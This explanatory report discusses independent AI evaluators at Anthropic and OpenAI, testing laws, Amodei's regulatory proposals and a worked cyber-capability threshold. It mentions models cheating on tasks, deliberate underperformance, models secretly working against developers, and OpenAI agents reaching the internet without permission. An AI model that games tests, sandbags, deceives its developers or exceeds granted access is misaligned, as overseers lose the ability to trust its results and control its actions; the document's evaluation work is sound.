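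In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

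Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. This is a serious limit for a biology threshold, because readers can't know whether an unwelcome result has gone unpublished.

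OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, retests a capability threshold. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

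Critics say the access falls well short of an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but he too thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

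METR publicly reported in its November review that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, which is the best evidence so far that deep access helps. But both companies offer access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so a tester that depends on future access has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

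### What the law asks of testers

The EU's Code of Practice deals most directly with how to test. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find an evaluator after an early search. They must also try to draw out as much capability as realistic attackers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. These requirements address two of the main reasons for misleadingly low scores, but the exceptions allow a company to rely on its own tests.

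California's SB 53 leaves more to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Under a separate California measure, AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, AI auditors would have to register with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency. A registry makes it easier to find and remove bad auditors, but it doesn't ensure that registered auditors try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.

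Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois (SB 315). Under any law of this type, a developer with a useless cutoff will pass an audit if auditors may check only that it followed its own framework and may not question the cutoff itself.

Readers should also check which document the law applies to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that companies will write one document for the law and follow another. A public promise in one document may not be enforceable through the other, though having two isn't evidence of bad faith.

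### What Amodei's proposals would add

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes most fully. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

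Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Finally, regulators could stop models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

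The most important change for thresholds is that a qualified agency would set them instead of the developer, so a company could no longer revise a cutoff just as its model approached it. But Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no threshold values, so the agency would still have to make the choices about questions, feedback and renewal. Mowshowitz doubts that the testing and risk reports would be enforced strongly enough, since a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to. Others object to the whole approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

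Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. This would help keep thresholds informative, because a developer that lowered a score without reducing the danger could still be sued.

Amodei's outline is stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, while Amodei now wants states to be able to go further. A rival bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would license independent assessors and let the commerce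 secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Deciding beforehand what would count

A developer that sees the results before deciding how to interpret them can usually choose the interpretation that suits it. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. If the cutoff had been 40 hours, the counting rule would have determined whether the model crossed it. Testers should therefore publish their rules for handling cheating, broken questions and missing data before the first run, along with the result that would trigger each response.

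Barnett and Thiergart suggest "red lines", at which development must stop, and "yellow lines", beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution. They also suggest stopping development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, so weak evidence would no longer help the developer.

Rules fixed in advance will sometimes be wrong, so someone needs the power to override them. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee. A safer arrangement would let leaders add safeguards freely but require an outside reviewer's agreement to remove any. A developer could also set a rule so lenient that it never applies. Outsiders can check for this by applying the rule to earlier models and seeing whether it would have flagged any that turned out to be dangerous.

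### A worked cyber threshold

The specification below is invented. It covers a threshold similar to OpenAI's Critical level, and its numbers show the reasoning, not recommended values.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Public threshold | Given only a general goal, copies of the model can take over a well-defended company network without human direction |
| Models covered | Every checkpoint before staff use it for research, and every release version |
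| Elicitation | No refusals; fine-tuning on cyber tasks; 30 copies that share notes, with 100 million tokens each per network attempt |
| Network test | 300 attempts across ten private simulated networks |
| Exploit test | 200 private tasks; cutoff of 24 per cent |
| Conduct | Any unauthorised access outside the test goes to reviewers, whatever the score |
| Feedback | One verdict per checkpoint, with no scores until testers retire the questions; the number of checkpoints tested is public |
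| Renewal | Testers replace a quarter of the tasks and networks every two months and publish the old ones after a safety review |
| Testers | No equity in the developer; free to choose methods and publish; a year's wait before working for the developer |
| Expiry | After two months, or as soon as the developer trains the checkpoint further |

The choice of 300 attempts is based on the assumption that defenders would notice an attacker after ten tries. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Testers need 299 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Attempts on the same network resemble each other, so 300 attempts on ten networks provide somewhat weaker evidence than 300 independent attempts. The 300 attempts would use 900 billion tokens and cost $4.5 million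 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens.

For the exploit test, experts put the danger level at 40 per cent. The testers subtract 5 points for chance, 5 for better elicitation by outsiders, and 6 for progress, at 3 points a month over the two months until the next assessment. This leaves a threshold of 24 per cent.

The results lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Ruled out:** the model takes over no network and scores below 24 per cent. The developer needs no extra safeguards for that checkpoint.
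- **Not ruled out:** the model takes over one or two networks, or scores 24 per cent or more. The developer applies full safeguards at once, including for internal use.
- **Reached:** the model takes over three or more networks. Development stops until an outside reviewer accepts the safeguards.

Suppose a checkpoint takes over no networks but scores 29 per cent on the exploit test, and the developer claims that some tasks had leaked. The testers run 200 reserve tasks of equal difficulty while the safeguards stay in place. Under the published rules, the reserve score replaces the first one, so the verdict stands if the model scores 26 per cent, but the testers can change it if the model scores 15 per cent. Anyone who wants to change the cutoff has to apply the old and new rules side by side for six months.

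The 40 per cent danger level is still an expert guess, and simulated networks lack some of the defences of real ones. The conduct rule doesn't depend on that guess or on simulations. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May 2026, so under this rule outside reviewers would have been investigating their behaviour more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
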